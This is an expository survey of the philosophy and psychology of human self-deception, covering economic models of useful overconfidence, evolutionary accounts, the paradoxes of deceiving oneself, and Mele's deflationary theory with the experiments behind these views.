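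An honest person has another way to make herself start. She could decide in advance that the book is worth writing and promise to give a friend 15 if she hasn't begun by an agreed day. When the day comes, starting feels 10 worse than not starting, but not starting would cost her 15, so she starts. She gains the same 10 as the self-deceiver, and she would never make the promise about a book with a chance of 0.30. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people cannot bind themselves in this way, but where people can, the case for false belief mostly disappears.

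Scientific American reports a related objection, that if greater effort were the goal, humans would have evolved to be more motivated, without the drawbacks of a distorted view of reality. This is a fair point against an evolutionary explanation, but it matters less to Bénabou and Tirole, who take people's impatience as given and ask what an impatient person can do. They also assume in most of the paper that ability and effort reinforce each other. When ability can instead replace effort, as in an exam with a fixed pass mark, a person who thinks more highly of her ability may work less.

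People also can't simply believe what would be useful. In the full version of the model, someone who gets bad news about her ability can make herself more likely to forget it, for example by dwelling on praise or avoiding reminders. But she later knows she has this habit, so when she remembers no bad news, she has to ask whether there was none or she has forgotten it.

Imagine 100 writers with the same costs, rewards and impatience as before. Thirty have a 0.80 chance of success and get no harsh review. The other 70 have a 0.50 chance and get a harsh review, which nine out of ten forget. That leaves 93 writers who remember no harsh review, and only 30 of them are the abler ones. If they all understand this, each will put her chance at about 0.60, slightly above the group's true average of 0.59. So 93 per cent of the writers consider themselves better than average, and each has reasoned correctly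 from what she remembers. But none of them starts a book, because 0.60 is below the 0.67 needed to start one. If the 30 abler writers could have trusted their memories, they would have started and gained 40 each.

The same habit does good in a different group. If 60 writers have the higher chance and 40 the lower, 96 remember no harsh review. Each of those 96 puts her chance at about 0.69 and starts her book. The abler writers do as well as they would have with perfect memories, and 36 of the others gain 10 each from books they would otherwise have put off.

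Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a person can benefit from looking on the bright side when her tasks are very hard and her willpower is weak. When her tasks are only moderately challenging and her impatience is mild, she does better to be honest with herself. She may still deceive herself, because forgetting a particular piece of bad news can seem worthwhile at the time, even though the habit destroys her trust in good news. They quote a rule Charles Darwin used to avoid this problem. He had found that he forgot facts that contradicted his results far more easily than favourable ones, so he wrote the contrary facts down at once.

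Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) gives even a perfectly patient person a reason to be a little too hopeful. People enjoy looking forward to good things, and in this model they hold whatever beliefs give them the most well-being over time, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and the harm from decisions based on false hopes. Suppose a man gains 1 unit of pleasure while he waits for each percentage point by which he overestimates his chance of promotion, and loses a tenth of the square of the number of points through the resulting mistakes in his plans. If he overestimates by 1 point, he gains 1 unit and loses 0.1. At 5 points he gains 5 and loses 2.5, which is the best he can do. At 10 points the loss equals the pleasure, and at 20 he is 20 units worse off than if he had been accurate.

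The figures are invented, but the pattern is general, because a decision close to the best one is usually almost as good. Small errors therefore do little harm, while large ones can do a lot. People can inflate a belief more when little depends on it, as with the cancer patient who keeps her appointments. Unlike the writer's confidence, the pleasure of an inflated belief lasts only as long as the error does, since a man who knows that he has added 5 points can hardly enjoy them. Bénabou and Tirole are wary of explanations that rest on the pleasure of thinking well of oneself, because psychologists offer little guidance on how that pleasure grows with self-regard. If each rise in self-regard brought more pleasure than the last, people would look for risky tests of their ability instead of avoiding them.

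### Persuasion

The biologist Robert Trivers thought that self-deception helps people mainly through its effect on others. In an interview for Scientific American's *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, he recalls wondering in the 1970s why natural selection would produce such good organs of perception and then let the mind distort the information they gather. He proposed that deception works only when nobody detects it, and that self-deception might make the deception harder to detect.

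The psychologist William von Hippel later helped Trivers develop the idea. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that someone who knows he is lying may give himself away, and that keeping up the lie takes mental effort. A man who sincerely believes he is an excellent manager avoids both problems at a job interview. If his new employers find out that he isn't, they may go easier on him because he didn't mean to mislead them. He also benefits from showing more confidence than his ability justifies.

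This has some experimental support. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes a study in which von Hippel and his colleagues paid people to persuade others that a man called Mark was good, or that he was bad. The participants looked at the evidence about Mark in a biased way, came to believe the side they had to argue, and were then more persuasive, as Trivers had predicted. But their beliefs were about a stranger, and being wrong about him did them no harm. The same article reports research by the psychologist Cameron Anderson that is closer to the case of flattering beliefs about oneself. He found in 2012 that overconfident people have higher social status and that others see them as more competent.

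On this account, people can usefully overrate themselves more when their audience can't easily check. Florence Foster Jenkins sincerely believed she sang well, but the audience at Carnegie Hall could hear her and laughed. The interview candidate can overrate himself more safely because his interviewers can't watch him manage anybody. In Dufner's meta-analysis, the popularity of self-flatterers faded, as one would expect if acquaintances gradually check their claims.

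It is also unclear how much protection liars need. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed many experiments and found that people correctly tell lies from truths only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. If ordinary liars are rarely caught, humans had little reason to evolve a way of lying better that has serious drawbacks. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that in most such experiments strangers judge one another with little at stake and no chance to ask questions. People who live together for years may well do better.

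McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral discomfort of deceiving people and fail to ask whether what self-deceivers say is credible. They note that what self-deceivers say often differs from what they think, and that some repeat their assurances almost as a ritual. They suggest that such people are partly trying to send a signal to themselves. If so, a self-deceiver may be less convinced than he sounds, and so easier to correct.

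Persuasion requires the speaker to be unaware of the truth while he is speaking, but it doesn't obviously require him to stay unaware afterward. Von Hippel and Trivers suppose that people can deceive themselves by keeping some information in unconscious memory. In principle, the manager could then get the information back once he has the job, when he needs to know which parts of it he can't do. But the benefits they describe don't ensure that he would get it back in time, and he would still have a reason to deceive himself, since he would then want to impress his colleagues.

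The political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler offered a different evolutionary argument in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011). In their model, two rivals each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, the stronger takes the prize, and both lose something from fighting. Neither knows exactly how strong the other is, and each claims the prize only if he thinks he is stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a fight takes 20 from each rival, and a man has a 40 per cent chance of winning. If he judges his chances accurately, he will stay out, although fighting would bring him 40 − 20 = 20 on average, and his rival might back down. If he overrates himself, he will claim the prize and do better. But if a fight takes 60 from each, he would lose 20 on average by fighting, and he does better to judge his chances accurately.

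Overconfidence helps here only because the rule for deciding when to fight is poor. An accurate man could compare the odds with the stakes and claim the prize whenever his chance of winning was above 20 per cent. He would get everything the overconfident man gets and avoid the fights he had only a 10 per cent chance of winning. In the model, boldness can bring large gains when prizes are large and fighting does little harm. This supports false belief only for creatures that cannot be bold without it, and even they should overestimate their strength just enough to make up for the poor rule. They could still safely notice all their other mistakes.

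All these evolutionary accounts assume that self-deception exists because it was useful, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open question. Van Leeuwen rejected the assumption in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* (2007). A spandrel is the roughly triangular space between an arch and the frame around it, which is there whether or not the builder wants it. Van Leeuwen argues that the capacity for self-deception is likewise a by-product of mental features that people have for other reasons. For example, people have to attend to some things and ignore others, and they would never settle anything if they revised their beliefs after every odd result. People with these habits and strong desires will sometimes ignore evidence they should have considered.

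If he is right, we can't infer that self-deception benefits people from how common it is. A by-product can still be useful, so the writer who gains 10 by overrating her book still gains 10. But his argument does make it less likely that self-deception comes in the right amount or at the right time, since natural selection never adjusted it for her benefit.

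## Whether one mind can deceive itself on purpose

A writer may gain from overrating her book, but only if she can get herself to overrate it. Many philosophers have assumed that she would do this much as she would deceive anyone else. That assumption leads to two paradoxes, one about the state of mind she would have to be in and the other about how she could get into it.

### The two paradoxes

The static paradox is about the self-deceiver's state of mind. A dealer who deceives a customer into thinking that a car is sound believes that it isn't. If all deception works like this, a man who deceives himself into thinking he drives well must believe that he drives badly. Since he is also the one deceived, he must believe that he drives well, so he holds two contradictory beliefs at once, which seems impossible.

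This argument has two weak points. The first is the comparison with the dealer. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, notes that it requires the driver only to start out believing the truth, and he might have stopped believing it by the time he believes the falsehood. The second is the claim that nobody can hold contradictory beliefs. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, point out that we would contradict ourselves if we said that the driver both believes and does not believe that he drives well. But we can say without contradiction that he believes he drives well and also believes he drives badly. He might never put the two beliefs together.

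The dynamic paradox is about how the driver deceives himself. Deceiving someone is intentional, and people generally know what they are doing when they act intentionally. So the driver would know that he was trying to make himself believe something false. But a trick doesn't work on someone who knows it is a trick. He seems to need a strategy to deceive himself, but it seems the strategy can work only if he is unaware of it.

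According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these paradoxes have led a minority of philosophers, including Paluch (1967), Mary Haight (1980) and David Kipp (1980), to doubt that self-deception is possible. Haight thought that so-called self-deceivers are really deceiving someone else. Kipp argued that no motive or strategy could keep a person from realising that the belief he was giving himself was false. More recently, Steffan Borge has argued that what we call self-deception is a failure to understand our emotions and how they affect our lives.

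If Haight is right, correction is easier than it looks. Ellen, the student who avoids all news of her biology marks, would be pretending in front of her teacher. She would know how badly she was doing and could start revising whenever she liked.

But the sceptics' conclusion follows only if self-deception has to resemble the dealer's deception. Mele denies that it does, and argues that most self-deception is caused by desires that bias people's thinking without any intention to deceive. He compares the question to whether addiction is a disease. If researchers found that it wasn't, there would still be addicts whose behaviour needed explaining. Similarly, even if nobody can deceive herself in the way a dealer deceives a customer, we still need to explain why Ellen hurries away from her teacher while insisting that her marks are fine.

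### Division over time

Intentionalists hold that typical self-deceivers intend to bring about their false belief. Most therefore look for a partition that keeps the deceived person from knowing what the deceiver is doing. The simplest partition is time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an official who has taken part in something illegal. She destroys the records and creates false diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget doing this within a few months. When investigators look into her activities a year later, she consults the false evidence and sincerely concludes that she was not involved.

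The philosopher Roy Sorensen regards self-deception of this kind as a single event spread over a long period. He thinks it looks paradoxical only if we mistake part of the event for the whole. The official believes the truth at the beginning and the falsehood at the end, and she never has to believe both at once.

This solution requires her to forget both her part in the crime and her forging of the diary. José Luis Bermúdez suggests that people can lose touch with a long-term intention while still carrying it out. He also thinks that someone can remember the intention and keep the belief, provided she thinks the evidence would have convinced her anyway. An atheist might set out to believe in God because it seems the best bet, and practise the religion until he does believe. He may remember why he started, and conclude that God's grace led him to the truth by an odd route.

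Deceiving oneself on purpose is harder to do repeatedly than once. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who falsely writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day, then reads the entry weeks later and believes it. But Ike has also forged entries in his friends' diaries, and if he remembers that he does such things, he has a reason to distrust his own. He is in much the same position as Bénabou and Tirole's writer, who takes little comfort from remembering no harsh reviews because she knows that she tends to forget them. Someone who made a policy of deceiving herself this way would have to forget the policy as well as each forgery, and she could then no longer follow it deliberately.

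Robert Audi, commenting on Mele's article, says that Ike has caused himself to be deceived but is not self-deceived. Ike now believes the diary as wholeheartedly as anyone might believe a convincing document, and he has none of the inner tension that Audi considers typical of self-deception. Ordinary self-deception often seems to happen without any delay. A philosopher may persuade herself that her article is excellent while reading accurate criticisms of it in a rejection letter. So division over time probably explains few everyday cases. But the cases of Ike and the official show that a person who is willing to wait can deliberately give herself a false belief.

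The official would be hard to correct, even if her reasoning were sound. Butler advised people to look for their faults where they still had suspicions, but the official has none left. If she examines her diary carefully and fairly, she will only become surer of her innocence. Since she has forgotten the truth and destroyed her own record of it, she can learn it only from new evidence, such as a colleague's copy of a file. She might accept that evidence readily, because she no longer has a plan to resist it.

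### Division within the mind

Ellen avoids her teacher and feels confident about her marks on the same afternoon, so a partition in time won't explain her case. Donald Davidson proposed a partition within the mind. On his account, Ellen's evidence leads her to believe that she is probably failing. That painful thought motivates her to make herself believe that she is doing well, and she intentionally does something to bring about that belief. Both beliefs remain in her mind, and the painful one sustains the comforting one.

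Davidson thinks this is possible because a boundary in Ellen's mind keeps the two beliefs apart. She believes that she is failing and believes that she is not, but she never believes the contradiction that she both is and isn't. The boundary also has to shut out the rule that people should believe what their total evidence best supports. If she applied that rule, she would see that she was failing. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson thinks only that her mind is "not wholly integrated", not that it contains several agents.

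Other philosophers divide the mind more deeply. David Pears thought that the part that deceives is a separate centre of agency. Amélie Rorty described relatively independent sub-agents that can each have their own beliefs, desires and intentions. John King-Farlow had earlier compared a person to a large, loose committee whose members question, praise and deceive one another, and take irregular turns as chair.

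Sub-agents would solve both paradoxes, since one of them could know the truth and trick another. But Van Leeuwen points out that the deceiving sub-agent would need a lot: the aim of deceiving, a belief in the truth, a way of passing information to the rest of the mind, and knowledge of what the rest already knows. Critics also worry about a regress. If sub-agents are enough like people to deceive one another, they may also be able to deceive themselves, and then each would need sub-agents of its own. Mele objects that on such a theory nobody deceives herself, because one sub-agent deceives another.

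Davidson's boundary avoids the regress because it doesn't separate agents. But he still has to explain what keeps the boundary in place, and how a belief that Ellen can't notice guides what she does. John Heil replied that philosophers can explain irrationality without dividing the mind. His example is Wayne, who insults a student although he judges that he shouldn't. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson against Heil.

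William Talbott asks that any division used to explain self-deception be "innocent", meaning that we already need it to explain behaviour that involves no self-deception. This is reasonable, because otherwise a philosopher could invent a new compartment for every puzzling case. Some divisions seem to meet this condition. People can't search their whole memory for every question, so Bermúdez thinks someone could hold two contradictory beliefs without ever considering them together. The psychologists Stephanie Brown and Douglas Kenrick point out that people remember things better in the circumstances in which they learned them. Someone who learned a name while drunk at a party may recall it more easily at the next party. Some psychologists have also reported that people pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them, although philosophers disagree about whether this research applies to self-deception.

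Talbott thinks self-deceivers intentionally bias their own thinking because they want to hold a certain belief whether or not it is true. He does not think they intend to deceive themselves. He avoids the dynamic paradox by denying that people always know what they intend. He is convinced by how ingeniously self-deceivers resist the suggestion that they believe something only because they want to. If he is right, a self-deceiver will be especially good at rejecting the correct explanation of her mistake.

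Someone whose mind is partitioned has more hope of correction than someone who has forgotten the truth, because the truth is still there to recover. Kent Bach holds that in self-deception the truth is "dangerously close at hand" and that the person has to keep pushing it away. Michael Losonsky observes that people who have stopped deceiving themselves often say they knew all along. Their saying so is weak evidence, though, because they may be reading their present knowledge back into the past.

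How someone could recover the truth depends on what is keeping it from her. If Ellen has two beliefs that she never considers together, a question that involves both might be enough. Her teacher could ask how much she would bet on passing. If her memory depends on her surroundings, she might admit more in the exam hall than in her bedroom. But if a sub-agent is hiding the truth from her, it has a reason to keep hiding it. Because it has to know what she knows, it could change its methods when her teacher changed his.

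Brown and Kenrick suggest that people may store unwelcome information for later use. A man who usually denies that his wife is having an affair could be remembering the evidence in case he finds another partner or the marriage stops being worth keeping. He would then recall the truth when it helped him leave, by which time it might be too late to repair the marriage.

### Experiments on hidden beliefs

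The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to show that people hold beliefs that they hide from themselves. In *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon* (1979), they set four conditions for self-deception: a person holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. They studied voices because people dislike hearing recordings of their own. They played fragments of speech, asked people to identify the speaker, and measured electrical changes in their skin. When people failed to recognise their own voices, their skin often responded as though they had recognised them. As Gur and Sackeim had predicted, people who had experienced failure more often failed to recognise their own voices. People who had experienced success made more mistakes about other people's voices.

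The second result suggests a motive, but neither result shows that anyone held two contradictory beliefs. Mele argues that a person's skin may react to his own voice before he has formed any belief about it, even an unconscious one. Two other psychologists, Douglas and Gibbins, found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the skin may simply respond to familiar voices. In *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), they repeated that self-deception was not needed to explain the data. Sackeim and Gur protested that if Mele accepts only what people say as evidence of their beliefs, nobody could test for an unconscious belief. Mele answered that he accepts bodily evidence in principle and was objecting to these tests.

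A hidden belief that shows up only on a person's skin wouldn't help him much unless somebody showed him the readings. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a patient who came closer to revealing the truth himself. After a stroke, he seemed unaware of details on his left. Researchers asked him whether a target was present. When there was none, he searched for some time before answering. When there was one on his left, he said there was nothing there, but answered much faster. He seems to have noticed the target and realised that he needn't look elsewhere, so anyone timing his answers could have detected the target from his denials. He is a single patient with brain damage, and nothing suggests that he wanted the target not to be there, but his case shows that a person can use information while denying that he has it.

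For *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), Quattrone and Tversky asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told the students, falsely, that there were two types of heart and that people with one type lived longer. Some students heard that people with the better heart could stand more cold after exercise, and the others heard that they could stand less. The students rode an exercise bike for a minute and put their arms back in the water. Most changed how long they held out, in the direction they had been told was a sign of the better heart. Most also denied consciously trying to do so, according to the Stanford University News Service.

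Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these students believed they hadn't tried to change the result, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele thinks the second belief is unnecessary. The students wanted good hearts and knew what would count as a good sign, and he argues that this could lead them to hold out longer without believing, at any level, that they were doing so on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that to produce a false reading, something in the student has to register the difference between the time he could naturally bear and the time he is aiming for. They may be right, but a person can register something without having a belief about it, as a man walking in a high wind leans by the right amount without any belief about how hard it is blowing.

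In a later experiment, reported in *Effort denial in self-deception* by Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, women changed how much pain they tolerated when their tolerance seemed to be a sign of how good their skin would be in future. Their ratings of their own effort suggested a change in the opposite direction. Fernbach and his colleagues explain this without assuming that the women held contradictory beliefs. People are often unsure how far they chose to do something and how far it just happened, and they can favour whichever explanation suits them. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) proposes that this works only when a situation is imprecise enough to allow both explanations. If so, people could make such self-deception harder by keeping exact records of what they were trying to do.

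A significant minority of the students in the cold-water study admitted afterwards that they had tried to influence the result. They could use that memory to correct themselves, and they were pessimistic about their hearts. But even they couldn't work out what an honest test would have shown. The supposed diagnosis depended on how exercise changed their tolerance of the cold water, and by trying to change it themselves, they had prevented anyone from measuring the natural effect. They would have had to take a new test without trying to influence the result.

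### Saying what one wants to believe

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec treat the cold-water study as a model for self-deception in general. They divide the mind into one part that chooses what to do and another that infers the person's beliefs from what she does. They distinguish three levels of belief. Deep belief drives what she says and does, stated belief is what she says, and experienced belief is what she then feels to be true. She tries to deceive herself when she says something that differs from her deep belief, and succeeds if she comes to feel that it is true.

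They tested the theory on 85 students at Princeton. The students looked at 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, and classified each as more male-like or more female-like. They earned 2 cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group, but didn't learn how they were doing. They then went through the same characters in a different order. This time, before seeing each character, they also had to guess which kind it would be, and a correct guess earned another 2 cents. The three best guessers in one group would each win $40, as would the three best classifiers in the other.

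A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit her mistake or decide that the character looked male after all. Calling it male couldn't make her guess correct, and would probably lose her the 2 cents for classifying it correctly. The researchers compared how often students changed their original classification to agree with their guess and how often they changed it to disagree, since random changes should go both ways equally.

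| Group | Changed to agree with the guess | Changed to disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for guessing | 23.4% of trials | 8.6% | 14.8 points |
| Prize for classifying | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% | 6.6 points |

Some of this may come from a tendency to repeat the answer one has just given, rather than from wanting good news. But that tendency should be about the same in both groups, so the prize probably accounts for much of the difference between them.

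The theory explains why someone would do this even if it didn't convince her. Suppose a correct classification is worth 2 cents to her and a correct guess 8, because it might help her win the prize. She has guessed "male", but deep down she is sure that the character is female. If she calls it male, she loses 2 cents. If she calls it female, she proves to herself that her guess was wrong. Suppose she also knows that she would have said "male" whatever she saw. Then she learns nothing from saying it, and she still gives her guess even odds of being correct. An even chance of 8 cents gives her 4 cents' worth of hope, so she will say "male" if she values each cent of hope at more than half a cent of real money.

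Thirty students were especially biased, confirming about 76 per cent of their guesses on average. They did well at first, classifying 66.2 per cent of the characters correctly, but fell to 62.8 per cent in the second round. That cost them about 7 cents per 100 characters, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would do if they had more to lose. These students were no more confident than students who showed no bias. Confirming a guess raised confidence most among students who confirmed about 65 per cent of their guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer that moderately biased students didn't notice their bias, while the most biased ones were partly aware of theirs. They did not measure awareness directly, however, and admit they can't rule out that some students really came to see the characters differently.

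If they are right, the moderately biased students needed someone to tell them their scores. The most biased students already had reason to doubt their answers but kept giving them. So a person may have access to the truth and fail to act on it, because admitting it would end her hope.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who had produced nothing in about six years of work. Over sherry with friends, she announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. One of them said with a smile that she was never going to finish it, and she threw her drink in his face. She may have believed her own announcements, in which case she needed evidence from somebody else. Or she may have known that she was unlikely to finish and made the announcements as a kind of ritual. In that case she learned nothing from his remark, and he might have done better to ask what she had written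 that month.

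## Self-deception without an intention to deceive

Mele holds that self-deception is belief biased by desire. Philosophers call this account deflationary because it requires neither a hidden intention nor a divided mind. Mele points out that deceiving someone can simply mean causing them to believe something false. He once mistakenly told his son that the boy's keys were on his desk, and so deceived him without meaning to. In his view, people who mislead themselves are self-deceived when a desire causes the mistake in the right way.

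### Mele's conditions

Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, lists six conditions that are jointly sufficient for someone to enter self-deception. One of his examples illustrates them. A journal has just rejected a paper by an academic called Rex, who hopes it was wrong to do so. After reading the referees' comments, Rex decides that the referees had misunderstood two important but complex points, though their criticisms are in fact correct.

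The first condition is that the belief is false. If the referees had misunderstood Rex, he would have been biased but right, and Mele holds that nobody can be deceived in believing a truth. Nelkin (2012), in *Responsibility and Self-Deception*, is willing to count Rex as self-deceived even then, since his thinking would have been the same.

The second condition is that Rex treats the relevant evidence in a biased way because of something he wants. Without his hope, he would easily have seen that the comments counted against his paper.

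The third is that this treatment causes the belief by a normal route. Jurjako (2013) gives an example of an abnormal route in *Self-Deception and the Selectivity Problem*. A mother wants to believe that her son is innocent of murder. While searching for evidence in his favour, she slips on a wet floor, hits her head and wakes up convinced of his innocence. Her desire led to her belief, but only by way of the bump on the head. Mele admits that it is hard to say exactly which routes count as normal.

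Fourth, the evidence Rex has must favour the opposite conclusion. Mele includes this because other philosophers insist on it, though he doesn't think it necessary. He describes Betty, a campaign worker who hopes that her candidate isn't sexist. She goes through his voting record and questions people in her office, and may miss the obvious evidence so completely that everything she finds favours him. Mele would still call her self-deceived. If he is right, a person can deceive herself and yet draw the conclusion her evidence supports.

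Mele added the last two conditions in reply to critics. The fifth is that Rex consciously believes there is a significant chance that he is wrong. In the original story he may have no such doubt, and Mele would still count him as self-deceived, but suppose that as he reads he thinks the referees could well be right. The sixth is that he reaches his belief by reflective, critical reasoning and wrongly thinks he is reasoning properly. Rex goes through the reports point by point and believes he is following the arguments, but his hope is biasing his reasoning. This condition excludes a hungry cat who mishears a noise as food falling into her bowl. Hunger may have biased her hearing, but few people would call her self-deceived.

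None of this requires Rex to know that the referees are right or to try to fool himself, so he has no scheme to hide from himself. His mistake is also fairly easy to correct. A few days later he rereads the paper and the comments in a more impartial mood and sees, without any new evidence, that the referees were right.

### The cost of being wrong

Rex presumably wants many things to be true that he doesn't believe. To explain when a desire biases belief, Mele draws on a theory by the psychologists Friedrich, Trope and Liberman. They propose that people testing an idea mainly try to avoid the mistakes that would be worst for them. Someone accepts the idea and stops looking once she is confident enough that it is true, and rejects it once she is confident enough that it is false. How confident she has to be in each case depends on how much she would mind that particular mistake and on how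 much trouble it is to find out more. Mele argues that she doesn't have to work any of this out, because minding one mistake more than the other can direct her attention by itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with Josh, who loves a certain gourmet chocolate and wants it not to come from exploited farmers. If he wrongly concludes that it does, he gives up a pleasure that no other chocolate can give him, whereas he loses nothing he will notice if he wrongly concludes that it doesn't. It therefore takes much more evidence to convince him of the bad news than of the good. But suppose Josh works for an organisation that promotes fair trade among chocolate producers. He thinks he has a duty to describe the producer accurately, and he will lose credibility if his favourite turns out to come from exploited farmers. He wants the good news to be true as much as ever,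 but he is more sensitive to evidence against it.

A small calculation shows how much the thresholds can matter. Suppose the chocolate is tainted, and Josh starts with an open mind and reads a series of independent reports, each with a two in three chance of being right. He will believe the chocolate is clean as soon as the favourable reports are one ahead, but will believe it is tainted only when the unfavourable ones are four ahead. He then has about a 48 per cent chance of wrongly believing it is clean. If his new job reverses the two requirements, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. But if the chocolate had been clean, he would have had about a 48 per cent chance of giving it up needlessly under the new rule.

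In this calculation, Josh interprets every report he reads correctly, and his only error is stopping too soon. When he stops, the reports he has read favour the chocolate, so, like Betty, he does not meet Mele's fourth condition. Mele thinks that the fear of a serious mistake usually also makes people search selectively and misread what they find.

Friedrich applied the theory to people's opinions of themselves. Thinking worse of oneself hurts immediately. If thinking too well of oneself seems to do little harm, the mistake to avoid is lowering one's opinion without good reason. This would make favourable self-beliefs easy to acquire and hard to lose. The theory also covers people who believe what they don't want to be true. A jealous husband may decide on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, because he dreads trusting her wrongly even more than accusing her wrongly. Similarly,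 a student terrified of complacency might underrate herself.

Mele also describes an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that shows how bias changes with what is at stake. She asked 75 women and 86 men to read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease associated, in its advanced stages, with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, who weren't said to be at risk, the difference was much smaller and went slightly the other way. When the article described only modest dangers, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were as convinced as women who consumed little.

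The experiment supports the idea that threatening news makes people more critical of the evidence, but it is less clear whether it supports the theory about harmful mistakes. For a woman who drinks a lot of coffee, ignoring a real risk of cancer seems the worse mistake, so the theory might predict that she would take the article more seriously. The theory fits the result only if she gives more weight to the fright she would feel now than to an illness she might have later. That is plausible, but psychologists would need to measure which mistake people consider worse before seeing how they judge the evidence. Otherwise they can explain any result by deciding afterwards which mistake people thought was worse.

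### Why some desires and not others

Bermúdez (2017), in *Self-deception and Selectivity*, restates an objection he first raised twenty years earlier. Even when people strongly want something to be true, the desire often doesn't bias them at all. Most people who long to be rich know that they aren't. Bermúdez calls this the selectivity problem, and he thinks accounts like Mele's can't solve it.

Mele answers that people who share a desire can face different consequences if they are wrong. Jurjako recounts Mele's example of Gordon, a CIA agent accused of treason. Gordon's parents and colleagues have seen the same evidence and all want him to be innocent, but his parents conclude that he is innocent and his colleagues conclude that he is guilty. For the parents, the worse mistake would be to condemn a loyal son. The colleagues would do worse to trust a traitor, because their lives depend on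 the verdict.

Bermúdez replies that this only narrows the problem. There are many things he could believe wrongly with little harm to himself, and on which his evidence is weak enough to allow self-deception, yet he deceives himself about only a few of them. He thinks the missing element is an intention to acquire the belief.

Jurjako raises the same question about intentions. If an intention explains why a man deceived himself on one occasion, we still need to know why he formed it then and not on other occasions when his desire was just as strong. Intentions can also fail, as when someone intends to become a basketball player and doesn't. Bermúdez answers that an intention can come from the way someone sees his situation, without any conscious decision. A husband might come to intend to believe in his wife because he sees doing so as an act of trust and loyalty, and as part of being the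 man he wants to be.

This may describe some husbands well. But a man who sees his belief as an act of loyalty will also find it painful to doubt his wife wrongly, and on Mele's account that pain could bias him without any intention. Neither side can yet predict which of a person's wishes will mislead him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers hope to make better predictions by taking emotion into account. They think self-deception also depends on whether the evidence is ambiguous and on how well the person thinks he could cope with the bad news. Mele and Funkhouser reply that we know too little about how beliefs form to expect a complete explanation of every case. That seems fair, since doctors can know that smoking causes cancer without knowing which smokers will get it.

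### What self-deceivers believe

Ellen feels a flash of dread when an email from her biology teacher arrives. Several philosophers think Mele's original four conditions leave out this kind of inner conflict. Robert Audi holds that a self-deceiver normally knows the truth, or at least believes it, while sincerely saying the opposite. Eric Funkhouser requires a conflict between what a self-deceiver says and some of what she does. Tamar Gendler thinks self-deception is a kind of pretence.

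Mele replies that suspicion is enough to explain such behaviour, as it could explain Dr Androvna's will and farewell letters. He added his fifth condition to cover such cases, but he still denies that self-deception requires conflict. In his view, a bigot who has no doubts can deceive himself.

Critics answer that some people's behaviour is so at odds with their words that only a belief in the truth could explain it. Some say that Mele has described self-delusion, a different condition. Lynch makes a similar objection to the critics' cases. He argues that people who know the truth and merely say or pretend otherwise are hardly deceived, and are closer to people who escape an unpleasant fact by refusing to think about it.

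Much of this dispute is about which cases count as self-deception, but the cases also need different remedies. Ellen will learn something from her marks if she only suspects that she is failing, but if she already knows, she has to stop avoiding what she knows.

Third, her confidence may go up and down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chan and Rowbottom's suggestion about a husband who sees evidence that his wife is unfaithful. His confidence in her collapses and he despairs. The despair then turns his attention to signs of her love, until he is more confident than his evidence warrants. If self-deception often works like this, the best time to raise a doubt would be soon after the bad news, before the person's confidence has recovered.

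Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández explain Ellen's behaviour differently. On their view, she believes that she is failing but mistakenly believes that she believes she is doing well. This explains how she can run from her teacher and yet be sincere when she says that her marks are fine. It also avoids the puzzle about contradictory beliefs, since one belief is about how she is doing in biology and the other is about her own mind.

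She would then learn nothing about biology from her marks that she doesn't already believe. To correct her mistake, she would have to notice what she does and ask why she would fear an email if she were sure of her marks. She might find this easier than facing the marks, or she might dismiss the fear as ordinary nerves.

Lynch and Mele object that if Ellen has no false belief about her marks, she isn't deceived about them. Her behaviour may not settle what she believes. She acts like someone who believes she is failing when she runs from her teacher, but like someone who believes she is passing if she also does no extra work. Funkhouser and Fernández would need a reason to treat the running as better evidence of her belief than the idleness. Some philosophers conclude that people like Ellen are somewhere between believing and not believing, and Funkhouser himself has suggested that in cases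 of deep conflict there may be no definite answer about what the person believes.

Dion Scott-Kakures shares Richard Holton's view that self-deceivers must also be wrong about how they came to their belief. Mele accommodates this view with his sixth condition. Fernández finds the condition too demanding, because it leaves out people who never reflect on their reasons. He also thinks it does not cover mistakes about what one believes.

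If Scott-Kakures is right that reflective reasoning is part of how Rex deceived himself, advising him to think harder may only lead him to reread the reports with the same hope. Someone who had jumped to the same conclusion without thinking might be easier to persuade, because she would have no arguments to defend.

### Whether people can control a bias they don't notice

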